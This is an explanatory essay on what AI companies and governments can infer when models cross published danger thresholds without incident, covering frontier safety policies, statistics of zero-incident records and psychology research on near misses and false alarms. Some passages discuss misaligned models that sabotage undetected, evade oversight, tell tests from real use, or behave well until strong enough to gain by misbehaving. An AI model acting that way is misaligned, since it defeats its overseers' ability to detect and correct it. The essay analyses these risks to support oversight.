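# What coordination remains possible after AI warning thresholds pass without incident

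## What warning thresholds are, and what it means to pass one without incident

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer says its model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. Frontier AI companies began publishing these thresholds in September 2023, in documents with titles like "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025 and that nine of the twelve used capability thresholds. California now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

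Since 2025, some models have reached these levels or come so close that their makers could not tell whether they had. Several of these crossings were uneventful, meaning that no one reported serious harm afterwards, but not all were. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a security incident and, separately, a possible crossing of the company's highest threshold for cyberattack. An uneventful crossing raises the questions of how far people should lower their estimate of the risk and whether they will still heed the next threshold, particularly if it concerns a different danger. The prospects for coordination depend on both answers, because companies and governments can coordinate around a warning only while they take it seriously.

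### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets warning thresholds in the usual form. It counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then tighten its security, and must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that level until it has worked out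 what safeguards would be adequate.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a named action if a named condition holds. The term comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea a year earlier. His worked example, which is more exact than most company documents, involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The condition holds if a model could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that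 a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

Directly testing whether a model meets Karnofsky's condition would involve making and releasing a weapon, so developers use easier tasks instead. Some are laboratory exercises with harmless stand-ins, but when Karnofsky wrote, most were simple tests such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails an easier task almost certainly can't do the real one, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. The results are therefore reassuring while models are weak, but become hard to interpret as models improve and people most want an answer.

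One remedy is to act at an early warning threshold, which is a lower level of ability, or a test result, that gives notice before a model reaches a capability threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations" for this purpose, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds" for its most serious capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

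When a model passes an early warning threshold and no harm follows, the warning has worked as designed, because it was never meant to predict immediate harm. People may forget this a year later, a problem METR worried about from the start. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR cautioned that no one could yet be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constantly sounding false alarms. Such alarms lead to the false alarm effect, in which people respond less strongly to warnings after earlier ones were not followed by the event.

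### What the thresholds were for

METR pitched the idea both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule that development stops if dangerous abilities appear and continues if they don't, provided the tests are accurate. Looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky puts more weight on the pressure inside a company. A developer that has said a model isn't safe to train without certain protections will try hard to have them ready, if only because falling short would be embarrassing.

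Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and the first company to adopt such a policy, also hoped to use important thresholds to move the whole industry. When a model reached one, the company would put its own safeguards in place, then use its evidence to urge other developers and governments to act (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026 Anthropic judged that this had mostly not happened, partly for political reasons and partly because it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

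The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. OpenAI used nearly the same words about cyberattacks in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). When a developer declares that a model has passed a threshold, then, it is often because the developer is unsure whether the model has the dangerous capability. This makes it harder to draw lessons when no incident follows, since the model may never have had that capability.

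### Misuse risk, misalignment risk and backup triggers

Anthropic (2023) distinguished two sources of catastrophe when it announced its first policy. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do harm, as when terrorists build a weapon with its help. Misalignment risk is the risk that a model does harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To address misuse, a developer can concentrate on who gets access and what the model will help them with, but the danger from misalignment can arise inside the company before any customer uses the model. A single ability can create both risks. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattack calls for safeguards against malicious users before outside release, and for separate safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use within OpenAI.

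Most early thresholds concerned misuse. METR's comparison lists biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research as the most common threats in company policies; fewer policies cover models that deceive their developers. Companies seldom said outright that models would reach the misuse thresholds first, but the way they and their advisers chose thresholds suggests they expected this. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, deliberately favored abilities that might emerge soon, and looked for them by asking what could go wrong if many users had a digital copy of a human expert. OpenAI set formal thresholds only for risks it could measure, and put autonomous replication and models' tendency to undermine their own safeguards in a separate category for further research.

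Another, simpler reason is that language models in 2023 were essentially chat programs. A chat program can advise a would-be poisoner but has little opportunity to sabotage anything on its own. Misalignment becomes a serious threat when people rely heavily on a model, give it access to sensitive systems and let it work unsupervised, which they only began to do later.

Thresholds for misalignment risk come after those for misuse, so they have to command attention from people who have already watched misuse thresholds pass. A backup trigger is a later condition, concerned with misalignment risk, that is supposed to prompt action even if earlier thresholds passed without incident. Companies don't use the term, but several have conditions that could serve as one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and enough capacity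 for independent action and subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Google DeepMind watches for models that are good enough at understanding their own situation and evading basic oversight that it cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control.

An AI research threshold is a capability threshold for models that automate or greatly speed up AI research, and it can serve the same purpose. OpenAI sets its "Critical" level at fully automated research. One sign would be a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI could sustain for several months. OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks could then emerge faster than it could find them through oversight.

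### Four readings of a quiet crossing

Suppose a developer announces that a model has reached the developer's threshold for biological weapons, releases it, and a year goes by without an attack. There are at least four possible explanations for why no attack happened.

The capability may have been less dangerous than people feared. Perhaps the developer announced the crossing as a precaution and the model fell short of the threshold. Or perhaps the model had the ability, but attackers lacked something other than expert advice. Karnofsky allowed in 2024 that tight control over materials and DNA synthesis might make a weapon infeasible even for someone with good advice. In that case the developer should raise the threshold and spend its effort elsewhere. Observers might also trust the forecasters a little less about other dangers, but only where the forecasts share an assumption. For example,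 a mistake about how hard laboratory work is has almost no bearing on whether a model would sabotage the training of its successor.

Another possibility is that the danger was real and the safeguards worked. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. If such filters work, few or no incidents would be recorded. A company should then stay just as vigilant, because the lack of incidents depends on it, and dropping the filters because of that record would be a mistake. Google DeepMind's rules leave some room for this mistake, since they allow weaker safeguards where past data suggest a low likelihood of attempted misuse. Counting attempts is certainly better than counting successes, which safeguards directly reduce, but safeguards that people know about also discourage attempts.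 A comparison with models of similar ability and weaker safeguards would be more informative. If those models have had no more incidents, the safeguards explain less of the record.

A third possibility is that the capability was dangerous but the world was lucky, or attackers were slow. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, and very few of those want to. A model can spread the expertise widely while the number of people with the motive stays small. On the primer's figures, an attacker might also need six months of work, so the first six months without an attack could be almost no evidence of safety. If each serious attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, three independent attempts would all fail about 73 percent of the time.

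On this reading, vigilance should not fall, and arguably should rise, because each month brings new opportunities for an attack. Failed attempts, if anyone learned of them, would be near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Harm may be avoided by design, as when a filter stops an attack, or by luck, as when someone accidentally spoils a culture, and the two cases call for different responses.

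Finally, harm may have occurred and gone unnoticed. This is more plausible for an intrusion into a computer network than for a pandemic. For misalignment it is close to the expected case, because Anthropic notes that sabotage with irreversible effects would generally be sabotage that no one had noticed. Testing before release gives less protection here than it once did. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape detection. If harm can go undetected in this way, an absence of reports is very weak evidence that none occurred, and the sensible response is to spend more on detection through better logs, closer monitoring and outside audits.

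More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the mix may well differ between biology, cyberattack and misalignment. A year without incident justifies relaxing only to the extent that the capability was less dangerous than feared. But we would expect such a year under any of the four explanations, so it cannot show whether the danger was overestimated.

### Learning or complacency

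Developers are sometimes right to relax a rule after a warning threshold passes without incident. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation instead, having concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not need the stricter safeguards. If that judgment was sound, keeping the old rule would have wasted effort and credibility. Bengio and colleagues weigh the drawbacks of premature measures against the danger of waiting for conclusive evidence while the risk grows.

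Complacency can look much the same. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions that a cautious person in 2020 might have written as grounds for a pause, such as an AI showing what looks like deceptive behavior. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them, and development went on. The argument is weakened by the fact that the conditions were chosen with hindsight, and some of the early signs may have proved milder than a person in 2020 would have imagined. Still, it makes a good case for writing thresholds down, because a written threshold records what people found alarming before they got used to it.

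In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) fear that AI companies are getting used to passing warning thresholds without incident. Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because no disaster follows. They concede that the companies' policy revisions so far are consistent with both normalization and honest learning, and they offer a partial way to tell the two apart. Revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance. By that test, a company that relaxes a biological threshold because a laboratory trial found little benefit to novices is probably learning. It probably isn't learning if it relaxes the threshold the month after a rival's release and argues mainly that nothing has gone wrong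 yet.

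## What probability theory says about an absence of incidents

The absence of incidents so far is weak evidence of safety, and statisticians can say roughly how weak. Geer (2015), writing about computer security, recalls a popular argument that treats it as stronger evidence. People who warned of a "Digital Pearl Harbor" were likely to hear that such an attack would have happened by now if it were at all likely, and that each quiet day made it more likely that it never would. This is partly right. A quiet day usually lowers a sensible estimate of the risk, but by much less than people suppose, and in some circumstances it doesn't lower it at all.

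### How high the risk could still be

When a new operation has killed no one so far, doctors still need to know how high its risk of death could be. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 medical journal paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives the rule of three: if an event has happened in none of n cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its chance in each case is at most 3/n.

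Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, set out the derivation for surgeons. Suppose the event has the same chance, p, in every case, and the cases are independent. It fails to occur in one case with probability 1 − p, and in n cases running with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which the clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

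(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is above about 30, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose a model with a dangerous capability has been in public use for 18 months without a serious incident, and each month counts as one case. The exact formula gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 15 percent on the monthly chance of a serious incident, and the rule of three gives about 17 percent. Even if serious incidents averaged two a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 18 months.

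The bound is the highest risk that the record alone can't rule out, and the actual risk may be far lower. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. They concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

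### A best estimate, and the assumption behind it

Someone who has to make a decision usually wants a best estimate as well as a bound. The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, supplies one. It starts from complete ignorance, in the sense that every possible value for the monthly chance of quiet, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the probability of n quiet months in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 quiet months is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next month will be quiet, given that the first n were:

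(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After 18 quiet months, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 19/20 chance that the next month will be quiet, which leaves a 5 percent chance of an incident. It gives a 61 percent chance that the whole of the next year will be quiet. Much of this pessimism comes from the rule's starting assumption that all values of the monthly risk are equally likely. That assumption puts half of the probability on incidents happening in most months, which almost nobody believes about any real danger. Laplace knew that the assumption mattered. From 5,000 years of sunrises he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise tomorrow, then added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident.

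Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much an estimate can depend on the prior, which is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing the data. Two people with different priors will usually reach similar estimates if they have plenty of data, but they may not if the count of events is zero. Even standard priors that are meant to be neutral can give different answers. After 18 months without an incident, Laplace's prior gives a 5 percent chance of one next month, while a common alternative gives 2.6 percent.

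Winkler and colleagues recommend using prior knowledge. They take an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the reaction rate, twelve times the known rate for the old agent. A doctor who expects the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and thinks it very unlikely to be five times worse, would get an upper bound of 0.11 percent from the same 167 patients. Most of the difference comes from the doctor's prior knowledge. Likewise, someone whose prior for a serious AI incident is 1 percent a month, held as firmly as if they had seen one incident in 100 months, should lower it only to about 0.85 percent after 18 quiet months.

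Assuming a high rate for something that hasn't happened yet can also make people underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder depended on how often the test gave false positives, and it had never yet given one. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, her chance was 1.8 percent, while the best estimate from all the available information put it at 5.3 percent. The pessimistic assumption about the test made the disorder seem about a third as likely as it was. In the same way, people who assume the worst about how often warnings about AI are false may dismiss a true one.

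### How much quiet a strong claim needs

Safety engineers often have to show that a risk is tiny. A widely cited standard for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program must run without failing before anyone can believe it has ultra-high dependability. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the program run perfectly for s hours, the chance, for that observer, that it will run perfectly for at least t more is s/(s + t). After 1,000 perfect hours, the program has an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion more would require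 a billion perfect hours first, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, 18 months without an incident give an even chance of another 18. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who is highly confident after a test of feasible length must have been highly confident before it, and they doubted that software developers usually had good grounds for that prior confidence.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. That rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This calculation applies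 the rule of three in reverse, and it is the easy case because it assumes no deaths. It would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, to show that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the failure-free test would take only two months. AI developers can likewise use the record to learn quickly about harms that happen every week, but catastrophes are so rare that a year or two without one is far too short to show that the chance of one is small.

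More testing helps only up to a point. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main weakness was now doubt about whether the test setup itself could be trusted. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise starts from the premise that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim. For example, an expert might be 99 percent sure that a system's chance of failure is at most 1 in 100,000, but unable to say anything about what happens if that judgment is wrong. In the worst case the system then fails for certain, so the most the expert can promise is a chance of failure no higher than about 1 percent, which is a thousand times the claimed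 limit.

### Putting numbers on the four explanations

Bayes' rule shows how much a year without a reported incident should change the probabilities of the four explanations for an uneventful crossing, which are listed in the table below. The calculation multiplies each explanation's probability at the start of the year by the chance of such a year if that explanation is true, then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent. The figures below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

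| State of the world | Probability at the start | Chance of a year with no reported incident | After one quiet year | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability less dangerous than feared | 40% | 99% | 43% | 46% |
| Dangerous, but safeguards work | 30% | 95% | 31% | 32% |
| Dangerous and poorly guarded, so quiet is luck | 20% | 70% | 15% | 11% |
| Harm occurs but goes unnoticed | 10% | 99% | 11% | 11% |

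For luck, the product is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The four products add up to 0.92, so the new probability of luck is 0.14/0.92, or about 15 percent. The probability of unnoticed harm rises slightly, from 10 to about 11 percent, because we would expect a year without reports if nobody could detect the harm. After a second quiet year, unnoticed harm is about as likely as luck.

The chance of a reported incident in the coming year falls from 8 percent to about 6.7 percent. A developer could fairly cite this reduction, but it holds only if the safeguards stay. Suppose that without them the chance of an incident in the second world would be 30 percent a year, the same as in the third. A developer that removed its safeguards because of a year without a reported incident would then raise the risk from 6.7 percent to about 14 percent.

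People can disagree most about the 70 percent chance of a quiet first year in a dangerous, poorly guarded world. Someone who thinks attackers need many months to prepare might put that chance at 90 percent, and the probability of luck would fall only from 20 to 19 percent. Someone who expected attacks almost at once might say 30 percent, and the probability of luck would fall to 7 percent. The people who were most alarmed about the near future should therefore change their minds the most. It would help if forecasters recorded before a release how likely they thought a quiet year was, since it is tempting to choose the number afterwards.

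### Why past quiet may not carry over

These calculations assume that months are independent and that each carries the same chance of an incident, but AI developers keep releasing new models, which may change that chance. If 18 quiet months span several models and the latest has been out for only three, then only those three months bear directly on it, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 percent a month. The earlier months are still some evidence, but how much depends on how similar the models are. Changes in use matter too, because the risk can differ between a month in which millions of people give a model access to their files and accounts and a month in which they mostly chat with it.

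Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with ordinary software. Even a small repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so engineers need another long run without failure before they can trust the repaired program. A good record with earlier products adds little assurance. If a development method has succeeded five times out of five, the rule of succession gives it a 6 in 7 chance of succeeding again, but only if the new product is of the same kind as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity. The same problem arises when a company cites the good behavior of its past models in a safety argument for the next one.

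The absence of one kind of disaster is also weak evidence about another. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI forecasters are sound or that they exaggerate every danger. The chance of a disaster from misalignment is 10 percent if they are sound and 1 percent if they exaggerate, which averages to 5.5 percent. A year without a biological attack has an 80 percent chance if the forecasters are sound and a 98 percent chance if they exaggerate. After such a year, the probability that they are sound drops from 50 to 45 percent, and the estimate for misalignment drops from 5.5 to 5.0 percent. This example favors the skeptic, because it assumes that a forecaster who is wrong about biology is wrong about everything. If the two forecasts have nothing in common, the estimate for misalignment shouldn't change.

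A year without incidents can be weak evidence that a model is aligned, because a misaligned model might behave well as long as it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving. Suppose the prior probability that a model is misaligned in this way is 10 percent, and the chance of a year without incidents is 95 percent if it is misaligned and 99 percent if it isn't. After one such year, the probability of misalignment is still about 9.6 percent. It would take about 18 such years to bring it down to 5 percent. If a misaligned model would never misbehave while weak, a year without incidents is equally likely whether or not the model is misaligned. Such years then provide no evidence until the model is strong enough to have a real opportunity to gain by misbehaving, and by then the evidence may come too late to be useful.

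### Disasters that would leave no one to count them

Some catastrophes would leave no observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate the risk of such events from past frequencies, as they do with asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, will systematically underestimate it, because no one can find the extinction of their own species in the historical record. The "anthropic shadow", named after the anthropic principle, is the set of histories that no one could have survived to observe. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a blog post critical of the idea, describes a popular version of it. According to this version, our having survived the Cold War is no evidence that nuclear war was unlikely, because even if 99 percent of possible worlds had destroyed themselves in the 1960s, we would still find ourselves in one of the others.

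Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against this view, which would mean that a long stretch without an extinction caused by AI tells us nothing about the risk of one. Thomas argues that a second effect cancels the first. In a simple example, each decade has an unknown chance, P, of a crisis, and each crisis has an even chance of killing everyone. After ten decades, the survivors count two crises. If they take their survival for granted, the value of P that best fits their record is one in three. This is higher than the one in five they observed, because many of the worlds with more crises have no survivors to count them. But survival is also evidence that crises are rare. Once the survivors take that into account, the best-fitting value falls to one in five.

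The probability of such a record is proportional to P² × (1 − P)⁸ × ¼, where ¼ is the chance of surviving both crises. The ¼ is the same for every value of P, so it does not help distinguish one value from another.

The dispute is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Thomas compares two researchers. One seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet, and learns little or nothing about the diet from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. The other picks ten young people on the diet at random and finds them all alive at 100, which is very good evidence in the diet's favor. Defenders of the anthropic shadow think we are like the first researcher. Thomas thinks we can't tell from the analogy alone, but that mathematically we are like the second. In an earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Toby Crisford also rejects the effect,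 though he describes himself as extremely uncertain.

Thomas's side has the stronger argument for AI thresholds. Everyone now judging the record was alive before the first crossings and could have estimated in advance how likely a year without incidents was, much like the second researcher, who chose young people and waited. In any case, most of the harms in company policies would leave billions of people alive to observe them.

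A more ordinary selection effect is harder to dismiss. Thomas describes a woman who fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide. She catches only large fish, but she can infer little from this about how many small ones are in the pond. The public record of AI incidents is also selective, since it includes only what someone detected and chose to disclose.

### Rising doses and failed warnings

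In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends people whose warnings repeatedly fail to come true. In his example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug, and a doctor advises against taking 100 milligrams because no one knows if it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient trusts the doctor less each time. The patient then dismisses the last warning, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. None of the doctor's warnings was false, because each said only that the new dose might be dangerous. Alexander sees the patient's mistake in people who dismiss concern about the next, larger AI model because earlier concern about smaller ones came to nothing.

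The rule of succession misleads here because it assumes a constant risk. Suppose instead that a patient's dose is raised in ten steps, and the lethal dose is equally likely to be reached at any of them. The risk then rises with each step the patient survives, from 10 percent at the first step to 20 percent at the sixth and 100 percent at the tenth.

This example assumes a lethal dose within reach, which is open to objection. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists by the year 2500. That is reasonable, but it is little evidence about the next five models. We can instead assume a 50 percent chance that none of the ten doses is lethal, and spread the other 50 percent evenly over them. After five safe doses, the chance that the whole range is safe has risen from 50 to 67 percent, so the skeptic is right to feel more confident about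 the drug. But the risk from the next dose has also risen, from 5 to 6.7 percent, which justifies the doctor in being a little more worried about it.

The reply to Alexander is that people who repeatedly give failed warnings should lose credibility, or else no failed warning could ever count against anyone. He accepts this for some warnings. His example is Penny Panic, who says before every election that a certain party will abolish democracy if it wins. The party wins repeatedly and democracy survives. The risk doesn't rise with each election as it does with each larger dose, so people should trust Penny less, at a speed that depends on how confident she was. If Penny says 90 percent, a friend says practically zero, and someone starts out thinking they are equally likely to be right, that person's estimate should fall from 45 percent to 0.09 percent after three terms in which democracy survives.

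Warnings that give a low probability lose much less credibility when nothing happens. Alexander imagines two theories about Western weapons for Ukraine. In the first, each new type of weapon has a 2 percent chance of provoking Russia to use a tactical nuclear weapon. In the second, it has no chance of doing so. Someone who starts with even odds between them should still give the first theory a 48.5 percent chance of being true after three deliveries with no nuclear strike. It would take about 114 such deliveries to weaken the 2 percent theory as much as one would weaken a theory that put the chance at 90 percent.

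Alexander's defense therefore protects a forecaster who says that each stronger model has a small but growing chance of being the first to cause a disaster, but not one who wrongly predicted that a particular model would probably cause a disaster within a year. It also does little for people who never give a number, because no one can tell how surprised they should be when nothing happens. This makes many public accusations of crying wolf hard to settle. Even small probabilities add up over many crossings. If a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance of disaster at each crossing, the chance of seeing none is 36 percent over 50 crossings and 5 percent over 150. Fifty quiet crossings would not discredit that forecast, but 150 would cast doubt on it.

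When a forecaster loses credibility, people should return to the estimate they would have made without that forecaster. Alexander's example is a pundit who wrongly predicts that the aging Fidel Castro is about to die. People should then go back to the actuarial table, where his risk of death still rises every year.

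## Experiments on how people respond to near misses and false alarms

Bayes' rule shows how far people should relax after a danger passes without harm. Psychologists have studied how far they actually relax, in experiments involving space missions, hurricanes, icy roads and small cash gambles. Participants often relaxed more than they should have after a near miss. False alarms did less damage than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

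### Near misses that reassure

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, suspected that organizations learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes, even when luck prevented a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and gave a clearly worse rating only to the manager whose mission failed. An organization that judges its managers this way will sometimes promote people who took bad risks and were lucky.

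In later experiments, participants made the risky choice themselves. In one computer simulation, they ran a vehicle's daily operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage. Everyone read the same data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often, because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

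Dillon and Tinsley concluded that Bayes' rule, which might have justified some of this, didn't explain it. Participants felt safer, but they did not necessarily think failure any less probable. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling of safety comes from association and the probability estimate from following rules. If so, a company could publish the same risk estimate for years while its staff became steadily less careful.

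Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that near misses also make people less careful about natural disasters. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a press release on their research, both professional risk experts and the general public took less care when another disaster threatened if they had experienced a near miss with a flood or hurricane. The storms were hypothetical, however, and people might act differently if a real one were approaching.

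### "It held" and "it almost happened"

Some near misses don't reassure people. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, asked people how they would respond to a hurricane threat. Some knew nothing about earlier storms, some read about a harmless near miss, and some read about a near miss that came with conspicuous bad news. People who read about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. They were no more willing to take risks, but they felt more optimistic in general, which helped explain why they did less.

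People can interpret the same event in two ways. Suppose a hurricane heads for a town and turns away at the last minute. One resident decides that the town can cope with hurricanes because it survived this one, while another decides that it was nearly destroyed. Researchers call the first interpretation "resilient" and the second "vulnerable", and AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, uses their labels.

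*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's summary of a later set of experiments. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

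We can conclude that defenses held only if something tested them. Suppose a roof is equally likely to be strong or weak, a hurricane always destroys a weak roof and never a strong one, and an approaching hurricane has a 30 percent chance of hitting. If the hurricane hits and the roof stays on, the roof is strong. If the hurricane turns away, the chance that the roof is strong is still 50 percent. An owner who was away and learns only that the roof is intact should put that chance at 1/(1 + 0.7), or 59 percent. People who feel safer about a roof because a storm missed it are wrongly treating luck as evidence that the roof is strong.

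Likewise, a quiet year tests an AI company's filters only if someone tried to get past them. If the filters blocked several serious attempts, that shows they worked, but also that someone wanted a weapon. A company that reports only that the filters worked encourages its readers to relax.

The AIHA article calls the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. It argues that most people have never had a serious accident, so precautions seem to them to guard against a danger that isn't there. But real close calls may be more alarming than this suggests. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a survey of agricultural science students in Ireland, includes 106 who had had a near miss on a farm in the past year. Between 78 and 91 percent of them, depending on the hazard, perceived a high risk of injury. The survey can't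 show that the near misses caused this, because students who do dangerous work may have more close calls and also know that the work is dangerous. Still, escaping from a bull gives a person a much clearer idea of what could have happened than reading a paragraph about a storm does.

### Never having met the rare event

People usually learn about rare dangers from experience rather than from stated probabilities. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked how much this affects people's choices. Their first example is a vaccine that causes a high fever in up to one child in 1,000 and a seizure in about one in 14,000. A parent who looks up these figures may worry, while a doctor who has vaccinated many children has rarely seen either reaction.

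In one experiment, 100 students at the Technion in Israel made a series of choices between two options. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32, where the gamble is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if students who learned from experience gave rare events too little weight.

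Many of these students had never seen the rare event. They stopped after a median of 15 presses, or about seven per button, and an event with a 10 percent chance fails to appear in seven presses 48 percent of the time. On average across the problems, 78 percent of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

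Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that these unlucky samples explained almost all of the effect. They reanalyzed the choices using the frequencies each student had seen instead of the true odds. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, which holds that people overweight small probabilities. In their own experiment, 46 students estimated the odds after sampling, and their estimates typically differed by only about 6 percentage points from the frequencies they had seen. On this view, people accurately judge how often they have seen an outcome, but their samples are too small.

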